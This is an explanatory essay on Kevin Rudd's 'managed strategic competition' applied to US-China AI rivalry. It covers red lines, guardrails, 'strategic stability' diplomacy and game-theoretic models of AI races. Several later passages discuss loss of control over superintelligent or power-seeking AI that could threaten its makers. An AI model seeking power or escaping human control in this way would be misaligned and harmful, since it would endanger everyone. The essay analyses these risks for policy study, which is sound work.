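# Managed Strategic Competition and Transparency in US-China Relations on AI

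## What managed strategic competition means

Managed strategic competition is a proposal for keeping the rivalry between the United States and China from turning into war. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, put it forward in 2021. The two governments would agree on a few firm limits, mostly on military conduct, compete freely in most other fields, and cooperate where both stand to gain. Rudd was thinking mainly of Taiwan, trade and climate change. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since become one of the main things the two countries compete over, and their governments have begun official talks about its dangers.

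The two countries are also the leading developers of AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers in Shanghai, draws on figures from Stanford University's AI Index. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese companies released 30. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, which ranks models using people's comparisons of their answers. The gap in private investment is far wider, with American investment roughly 23 times China's.

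### The reasoning behind the proposal

Rudd was responding to the end of an older arrangement. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, describes it briefly in *Kevin Rudd's The Avoidable War* (Thornton, Medcalf and colleagues, 2022), a set of four reviews of Rudd's book with his reply. She writes that from 1979 to 2019 the United States tolerated Communist rule in China so that it could work with Beijing on shared aims, while China stopped fomenting revolution and concentrated on modernising. Neither side wrote this down. Rudd (2021) wrote in *Crisis management* that by July 2021 an "undisciplined" competition had replaced this arrangement, and the two governments had no new framework to guide them.

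In *Short of War*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Rudd argued that the United States and China should set up procedures like those Washington and Moscow put in place after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but without first coming so close to war.

The case for such rules starts from a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Rudd (2021), in *Managed Strategic Competition*, a speech to a forum of China's foreign ministry, assumes that states will seek safety by tilting the balance of power in their own favour and so make other states less secure. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its best-known treatment in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". Suppose two countries face each other across a strait and neither wants war. One fears invasion and moves missiles to its coast. The other cannot tell whether the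 missiles are there to repel a landing or to cover one, so it deploys missiles too, and the first country ends up in more danger than before. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. Some uses of AI fit the second condition well. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a government repair its own networks or break into a rival's.

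Whether rules can help rivals depends on the kind of contest they are in. A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two countries divide a disputed island. It is positive-sum when both sides can gain, as when two navies avoid collisions by agreeing on how their ships should pass each other. If the whole US-China rivalry were zero-sum, the two governments would have nothing to agree on, since any limit that helped one would hurt the other equally. Rudd's plan assumes a mixture. The two powers want incompatible things in many fields, but both would lose badly in a war, including one started by a collision at sea. Rudd told Axios in *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"* (2022) that the two sides needed at least a few basic rules, if only to keep from "blowing each other's brains out" through some accident.

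### Three tasks

The fullest short statement of the plan comes from Rudd's 2022 book, *The Avoidable War*. A joint framework, writes Rudd in *China and the U.S.*, an excerpt from the book, would have to do three things:

- **Red lines.** A red line is an act that a state has made known it will answer with force or another grave step. The two governments would agree on principles and procedures for steering around each other's red lines, where crossing one by mistake would probably lead to military escalation. Taiwan is the leading example.
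- **Open competition.** They would identify the areas where each accepts all-out rivalry as normal. Rudd lists foreign policy, economic policy, ideology and the development of technology, and gives semiconductors as an example.
- **Cooperation.** They would define the areas where working together continues and both encourage it, such as climate change.

The book also suggests specific trades, which Thornton summarises in her review. Washington could end high-level official visits to Taipei, while Beijing could cut back its military exercises around Taiwan. In the South China Sea, China could stop expanding its footprint and respect freedom of navigation, while the United States and its allies could reduce their operations there. Each side would still seek every advantage it could within the agreed limits.

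Rudd wants very senior officials who answer for the whole relationship to negotiate the framework. On the American side he names the president's national security adviser, who coordinates all the agencies. For China he suggests the director of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces), or both. The same officials would then run the framework. If one side appeared to breach an agreement on red lines, for instance with a cyberattack, the matter would go straight to them for clarification before anyone escalated further.

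Rudd's framework drops the trust from President Ronald Reagan's motto for dealing with the Soviet Union, "trust, but verify", and relies only on verification. Each government would check the other's conduct with its existing national systems, which in arms control usually means satellites, radar and signals interception. Rudd acknowledges that the framework would make war less likely without ruling it out, and that it could not stop a covert attack that one side had planned in advance. It assumes that neither side sees any benefit in launching one.

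Rudd writes about both transparency and predictability, which are easy to confuse. Transparency means letting a rival see true information about one's capabilities, practices, rules or incidents. Predictability means that the rival can foresee what one will do. A navy could publish the position of every ship but give no hint of when it would open fire, which would make it transparent but unpredictable. It could also hide its ships and still be predictable, if it had fired on every vessel that ever entered a marked zone. Red lines mostly need predictability, and in *Crisis management* Rudd hopes each side will conclude that "clear strategic predictability advantages both". Checking a rival's compliance requires either some openness from the rival or very good intelligence. The national systems Rudd relies on for this work better on fleets than on software, since a satellite can find a data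 centre but can't show what the models inside can do.

### Where AI fits

Rudd places AI under both competition and cooperation. The book appears to put it under open competition, next to semiconductors. His 2021 speech to the Chinese forum put technology markets under competition but listed "limitations on AI warfare" among the subjects for cooperation, as part of nuclear arms control. In *Address to Glasgow University*, Rudd (2024) called AI the most crucial of the technologies the two countries were struggling over and described the contest in technology as "no-holds-barred, but non-violent".

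AI is relevant to all three tasks. Its use in nuclear command, the system through which leaders control nuclear weapons and order their use, is a matter of red lines, because an error there could start the escalation that Rudd wants to prevent. In Lima in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chip sales belong to open competition. By May 2026, the US Department of Commerce had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report that the Fudan researchers cite. The H200 is an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. American rules required that part of the revenue go to the US government and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried about tampering and hidden access, and Nvidia had delivered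 none of the chips when the researchers wrote.

Safety testing is the natural candidate for cooperation. If a terrorist group could use a Chinese model to help design a pathogen, Americans would be in danger too, so each country gains when the other tests its models well. In May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a step in this direction, a protocol on best practices meant to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

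Each of these examples isolates one use of AI, but the uses share the same hardware and often the same model. A batch of chips can train a system that a company sells, an army adapts and a safety team examines. A test showing that a model can plan a cyberattack is both a safety result and information about a weapon. Export controls are similarly ambiguous. American officials defend them on security grounds, while the Fudan researchers see in the Washington debate a wish to stay dominant and stop China from catching up. Rudd limits open competition to "nonlethal" policy, but whether AI is lethal usually depends on how somebody uses it. Two governments applying his scheme would probably have to sort uses of AI one by one, and they would disagree about some of them.

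Rudd wanted negotiators who were responsible for the whole relationship, but in May 2026 the American representative in the planned AI talks was Bessent, who also led the economic negotiations. This could help, since the same person would handle both chips and AI safety. But it also makes AI safety easier to include in a trade bargain, and nuclear command is far outside the Treasury's usual work.

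### Guardrails and the word "competition"

American officials adopted much of this thinking under another name. In November 2021 President Joe Biden proposed "commonsense guardrails" to Xi Jinping, China's president, meaning agreed rules and contacts to keep competition from turning into conflict. Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States* (April 2023) lists Washington's aims as regular meetings, clarity about red lines, ways of handling dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft, and some stability as China's nuclear forces grew. At a minimum, American officials wanted someone in Beijing to answer the phone in a crisis. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, China's military leaders would not take the Pentagon's calls.

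Beijing objected to both the guardrails and the idea of competition behind them. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said in March 2023 that what Americans called competition was a means to "contain and suppress China in all respects" and would lock the two countries in a zero-sum game. He added that guardrails meant China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked".

The Asia Society article makes the logic of Beijing's objection clear, though it sides firmly with Washington and calls some of Beijing's conduct farcical. A rule for how American and Chinese warships should meet in the South China Sea treats the American ships' presence as normal, and China wants them gone. Similarly, a government that accepts "competition" as the name of the relationship comes closer to accepting chip controls as fair. Thornton, no defender of Beijing, partly supports the complaint by faulting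 Rudd for giving "short shrift" to the role of American policy and domestic politics in the decline of relations.

Rudd had tried to make the word "competition" more welcome in China. He told the Chinese forum in 2021 that the Chinese term, *jingzheng*, goes back to the ancient philosopher Zhuangzi and joins two ideas: running together to see who is faster and debating together to see who is better. But China had still not formally accepted managed strategic competition by the time of Rudd's Glasgow speech, and Xi instead offered "no conflict, no confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation". Rudd did, however, see tacit acceptance in practice. After Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in 2023, China resumed high-level political talks and talks between the two militaries.

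### "Strategic stability"

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed on the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, gave it four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, differences kept manageable so that relations stop lurching "like a roller coaster", and a promise of peace from both sides. Beijing now accepts competition, but only in moderation and second to cooperation. Wang ruled out zero-sum games, which he defined as one side winning at the other's expense. China Policy's *'constructive strategic stability'* reports that a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, went further and said the two countries should be partners rather than rivals.

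The American version is less detailed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to a constructive relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", then discusses aircraft, soybeans and beef. It uses the word "cornerstone" for two new bodies for handling trade and investment. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) treats the phrase as a Chinese attempt to frame the relationship and says the White House then echoed it. The article notes that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

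In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, compares the two governments' accounts line by line. Liu concludes that American officials want a rivalry calm enough to bring sales and political credit at home, while Chinese officials want to change how the two countries describe their relationship. For Chinese officials, stability includes American respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, and an end to treating competition as central to the relationship. They also want time for China to grow stronger and recognition of China as an equal. The White House fact sheet does not mention Taiwan. Liu also points out that the new trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude advanced chips and AI.

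Her reading fits the language used when the two presidents met again in November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) described the basis of the relationship as "respect, fairness and reciprocity". "Fairness" and "reciprocity" come from the White House's wording in May, while "respect", now listed first, recalls the "mutual respect" in Xi's earlier formula. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, so they may yet agree on some of what the phrase means in practice.

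The word "guardrails" has come back with a narrower meaning. Trump said after the May visit that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. The researchers at Fudan, a Chinese university, recommend "safety guardrails" and show none of Qin's distaste for the word. This is probably because these guardrails would apply first to AI models and to criminals or terrorists who might misuse them, so neither country would have to concede anything about the South China Sea.

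### Criticisms and Rudd's replies

Rudd expected critics to call the plan naive and ask why a great power should restrain itself in such an important contest. He answered in *Crisis management* that Americans would gain a decade to rebuild their economic, military and technological strength, though he admitted that the Chinese might see the same decade as their own opportunity. The two sides cannot both be right about who will be ahead at the end, but they can both prefer waiting to a war whose outcome nobody can foresee. The plan requires only that shared preference and a belief on each side that it can safely wait. Those who argue for outright victory in AI tend to deny that waiting is safe, because they expect an early lead to settle the contest.

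The four reviewers in the 2022 roundtable mostly liked the idea but doubted that anyone would carry it out. Thornton wrote, "To have managed strategic competition, you need to have managers," and she saw none. She argued that Congress had taken over China policy and that a new administration in 2025 might overturn whatever Biden agreed. Rudd accepted the point about Congress but replied that the growing agreement between the two American parties on China could support a steady strategy across administrations, as it eventually did for containment of the Soviet Union. The record on AI favours Thornton, at least in part. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and after Trump took office in 2025 nobody scheduled a second. But his administration agreed to restart the talks in 2026, which suggests that it had not settled on a policy of confrontation.

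Rory Medcalf, who heads the National Security College at the Australian National University, thought the book gave little detail on how confidence-building measures work. These are modest steps, such as notices or visits, that make a state's conduct easier to predict. He also thought that guardrails depend on Chinese leaders being convinced that any military move against the United States would risk tragedy, and he saw no evidence that they were. Beijing had suspended practical military dialogue, an existing guardrail, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Rudd answered that no single visit decides long-term strategy, and pointed out that the two countries' foreign ministers had met again within weeks.

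Joseph Chinyong Liow, a political scientist in Singapore, saw Taiwan as the obstacle to managed strategic competition. Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal affair and is unlikely to negotiate over it, and nationalism in both countries might overwhelm even the most trusted negotiators. Rudd conceded much of this, but replied that a calculation of interests, above all the fear of losing a war, might push both governments towards managed competition anyway.

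Carla Freeman of the United States Institute of Peace asked why Xi would sign anything that limits his freedom to use China's power if that power is growing, as Rudd himself believes. Rudd called this perhaps the most critical question and said that if Xi had no interest, "we are all in trouble". He thought Xi had reasons to put off a military showdown, including China's economic problems and the strength of American forces. He therefore scaled down the aim to delaying a conflict, since preventing one altogether was unrealistic for now.

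Events since then have only partly met Freeman's objection. Xi has endorsed a framework for the relationship, but his own government worded it, and nothing published so far shows that it has restrained either side's forces or AI programmes. Rudd himself remains wary. He spoke by video to a conference in Beijing a week before the November 2026 meeting, and the headline of Caixin's *澳前总理陆克文：中美当前仍是战术性的稳定状态* (2026) gives his view that the stability between the two countries is still tactical.

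## How a zero-sum view of AI rivalry can raise the risk of disaster

Rudd's plan rests on the belief that the United States and China can both lose. How firmly each government believes this may affect the danger from AI. A government that sees a rival's success as no better than a catastrophe has little reason to slow down for safety, and a rival that knows this has to hurry too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this idea, and later models of AI races build on it. The model covers development teams of any kind, so it fits two countries only roughly.

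### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is its skill at building AI.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution it chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety.
- Enmity, e, is how bad it would find a rival's safe victory. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

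The team with the highest c − s wins. Here s is subtracted because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

When two teams both have an enmity of 1, their payoffs from any safe outcome add up to 1, so the contest is zero-sum unless a disaster occurs. A disaster leaves both teams with nothing, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. But a team with an enmity of 1 also gets nothing when its rival wins safely, so it doesn't care whether its rival wins safely or causes a disaster.

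Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but the more precautions it takes, the easier it is to overtake. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average, because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, with an expected payoff of about s − D. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

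s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to the maximum of 1:

s = min(1, D/e)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula for the leading team, which always wins in their equilibrium.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, and the danger disappears. The teams' skill and the technology are the same in all three cases. When enmity is 0.5, the leader cannot go above 0.4 because the follower would undercut. At a safety level of 0.5, for example, the follower would get a payoff of 0.25 for standing back and almost 0.3 for undercutting.

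The paper gives every team the same level of enmity, but this derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, the safety of American AI therefore depends partly on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. The size of the lead also matters. A narrow lead is the dangerous case in the model, although nobody can convert the slim American lead on Arena into a value of D.

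### More rivals and more information

To estimate the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions, but when µ is close to 0, skipping them is almost the only way to win, and the teams end up taking none.

The paper then compares three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, each team knows every team's. For each case, the paper finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1, which means the largest possible difference in skill equals the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

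| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. This pattern does not hold at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Other work supports the general pattern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

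The effect of information surprised the authors. In their model, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can respond only to the average odds. A team that knows a rival is right behind it will cut its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is lower, though, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, as the rows for an enmity of 0.5 show.

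This is weaker evidence against transparency than it may seem, because the model includes only information about capability, and the teams have no way to show each other their precautions or report an accident. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

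Laboratory evidence on racing is limited but is consistent with the idea that competitive pressure matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the participant's own risk, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. Because each participant's risk was private, the experiment tested the pressure to keep up but not how people respond to the risk of a shared disaster.

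### Two meanings of "existential"

Writers on AI races use "existential" to describe two kinds of threat. One is national ruin, as when a government fears that a rival with superior AI could dominate it permanently. The other is ruin for everyone, as when people lose control of an AI system that then threatens human survival. Fear of national ruin raises enmity and encourages racing, while fear of shared ruin gives both sides a reason for restraint, since the winner would suffer too.

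A government may accept that both dangers are real and still race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose the United States is about to build one and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because doing so carries the lower risk.

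The example depends on that equal ranking, which amounts to an enmity of 1. If the government expected China to keep control of its system, and thought Chinese dominance less than half as bad as losing control, the same odds would favour holding back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the equal ranking as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. But the paper adds that if defeat is less terrible, so is entering a race and losing it, which can make racing more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

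*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the fear of a rival's victory from the fear of losing control, in a model of two states that must each either race or pause. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. This translates to an enmity of W/(1 + C) on the scale Armstrong and colleagues use. Fear of losing control can therefore lower a state's enmity without making it like or trust its rival any better. For example, a state that expects to get nothing from a rival's victory has an enmity of only 0.2 if it thinks losing control would do four times as much harm as a safe win would do good.

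In their model a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about how capability affects the outcome, their formulas give two thresholds:

- A joint pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6. Below that, each state would do better to race while the other pauses.
- A state will pause even while its rival races once C reaches about 8.9.

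Between the two thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the loser would keep 30 percent of the benefit of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So reassurance about what the winner would do can make a pause possible even if nobody's estimate of the technical danger changes.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar middle region in a model where two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Racing is the only equilibrium if that risk is low, and pacing, where the leader stops at times to let safety research catch up, is the only one if it is high. In between, both are possible. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances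 almost as fast as capability can. The model is of profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Others doubt that a worse disaster would restrain anyone. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait or deploy. The disagreement is about whether a state's own restraint makes disaster less likely. A worse disaster gives a state much more reason to wait if waiting lowers the risk, but no more reason if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

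Leaders may also discount the shared danger because it seems further off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats defeat by a more capable rival as an immediate threat and treats as a future one misaligned AI, which does not act as people intend. States that value relative capability above safety then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

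Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This shows that concern has grown, but it's weak evidence of how much harm leaders perceive, because none of it shows how a president or party leader would weigh loss of control against defeat.

### Three dangers of racing

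Armstrong and colleagues model only one kind of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI. The risk of being overtaken is the simplest. At most one country can come first, and it may not be the United States, despite what President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may suggest.

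War could start in several ways. Automating weapons faster would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each enter a confrontation believing they would win. A state that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis.

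Rendall and colleagues doubt the last of these scenarios. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would have even less reason to strike. The authors think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Mistakes about intent could be dangerous before superintelligence arrives, or even if it never does. In *Beyond the AI Race*, a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that the idea of a race leads officials to read even precautions as hostile moves. A malfunction can then look like a coordinated attack, and fast AI systems leave officials little time to find out which it was.

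The third danger, loss of control over AI, is new. A race shortens the time available for safety research and takes people and money away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes joint research and public debate harder. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Surveys are a poor basis for exact probabilities about unprecedented technology, but they show that many researchers share the concern.

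Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the zero-sum view of AI rivalry to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who reasoned the same way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different conclusion from the same danger, arguing in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. At an enmity of 0.5, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 40 percent. But their model treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out what the leader does to get ahead. If the effort to widen the lead also convinced the follower that defeat would mean ruin, raising enmity to 1, the chance of disaster would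 rise to 70 percent.

Rendall and colleagues also object that China might attack before the American lead became decisive, that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States, and that Washington might not use its lead to work on safety. They favour safety work, whether countries do it alone or together, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

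### How the case for racing counts against it

Calls for a race rest on two main assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman grant both, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect racing to be extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to stop an American project by force. The United States could avoid this in only three cases. Chinese leaders might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but one large enough to produce superintelligence would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the contest would have to be close, which would leave no spare time for safety.

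If the same assumptions are true, losing control of AI is also more likely and more harmful. A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give one state such an advantage, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Even if the makers kept control, a small group would hold decisive power over its fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman see this as a threat to the democracy that an American project would claim to defend.

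They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only if it expected the other to race. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough reason to hold back.

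That figure depends on the numbers they chose and on leaders sharing their view of the danger. A leader who believes in the military advantage but not in the risk of losing control would value racing alone much more.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show more clearly which beliefs have to change. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every cognitive task. They first assign numbers to the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, though only the order of the numbers matters much, and revise them as their argument proceeds.

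| View of the contest | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, a joint race is worse than before, but racing is still the better choice whatever the other side does, because racing alone is still worth 4. Warnings about how badly a joint race could end are therefore not enough to change the incentive. It changes only when a state stops believing that it would gain more by racing alone than by joint restraint. In the last row, each side prefers to hold back if it sees more than a one in three chance that the other will too.

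The two papers reach this conclusion for different reasons. Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and argue that pursuing it is too dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would be decisive. If they are right, part of Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weaker, because China would have less reason to attack an American project that could not give the United States a decisive advantage.

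Neither paper shows that a state should hold back when its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that question open, but they call such certainty unrealistic because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too.

### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows teams down, which may be only partly true. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, one reader suggests that an AI may need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. A company can't sell a system that ignores its instructions, so the benefits of some precautions make up for the time they take. If safety slowed teams only a quarter as much as the model assumes, a lead of 0.2 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.8. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 20 percent.

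Supporters of racing can go further and argue that safety depends on speed, because researchers learn most from the systems they want to make safe, and more capable AI could help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But if racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And faster AI research does little to speed up the political work that safety requires, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival.

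AI rivalry may also produce no single winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require a lead of many AI generations, which would be hard to achieve. Followers can copy what leaders have done, steal their models or sabotage their data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself could still create a large gap, but the authors argue that such speed would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

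A race without a single winner would be safer in that losing would no longer mean ruin and enmity should fall. But it could also be more dangerous, because the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues point out. Everyone's safety would then depend on the precautions of every developer that built one, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's.

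States are also made up of people and companies with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that American elections can reward short-term choices that harm the country's long-term interests. Companies that want fewer rules have a reason to make the rivalry sound zero-sum, whether or not their government sees it that way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms use the language of national security to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

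Races can also begin inside one country. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which players act out the development of advanced AI. Companies could start racing each other without any push from their governments, especially when they were left free to develop AI as they liked. In some games, a state attacked because the leading companies in another country were neglecting safety. China did this more often when the race had narrowed to two American companies, and in those cases the competition that led to the attack was within the United States. The games show that such attacks can happen but don't measure how likely they are.

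## Whether the United States and China are racing for the same thing

In models of an AI race, the competitors are assumed to want the same prize. The United States and China could be competing for at least three prizes. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), if the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. Another is a stronger military, which AI well short of AGI could help build. A third is the world market for AI models and chips, which brings the country that supplies it revenue and influence over its customers. Two countries can compete hard for customers without either trying to reach AGI first.

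What a government is racing for affects its policy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government preparing for a war fought with AI has good reason to keep its best systems from other countries. A government competing for customers, however, has to sell them its systems. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, criticizes Washington for treating AI as "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor".

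### What American leaders want to win

The clearest official call for an AGI race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to advise it. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this as evidence of how far the idea of a race had spread. But the commission can only advise, and its focus has since widened. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, told Reuters that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The commission feared that China was collecting factory and business data unavailable on the open internet, and that this data would help it build better robots. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), issued in November, has one chapter on Chinese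 data and another on the "AI stack", the chain from chips to finished models.

The Trump administration subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Not all of the officials responsible for AI policy thought the race was to build AGI. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu collects their statements in a 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led White House AI policy at the time, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Krishnan's own version of the goal, quoted in Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), amounts to getting people everywhere to use American models on American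 hardware as much as possible.

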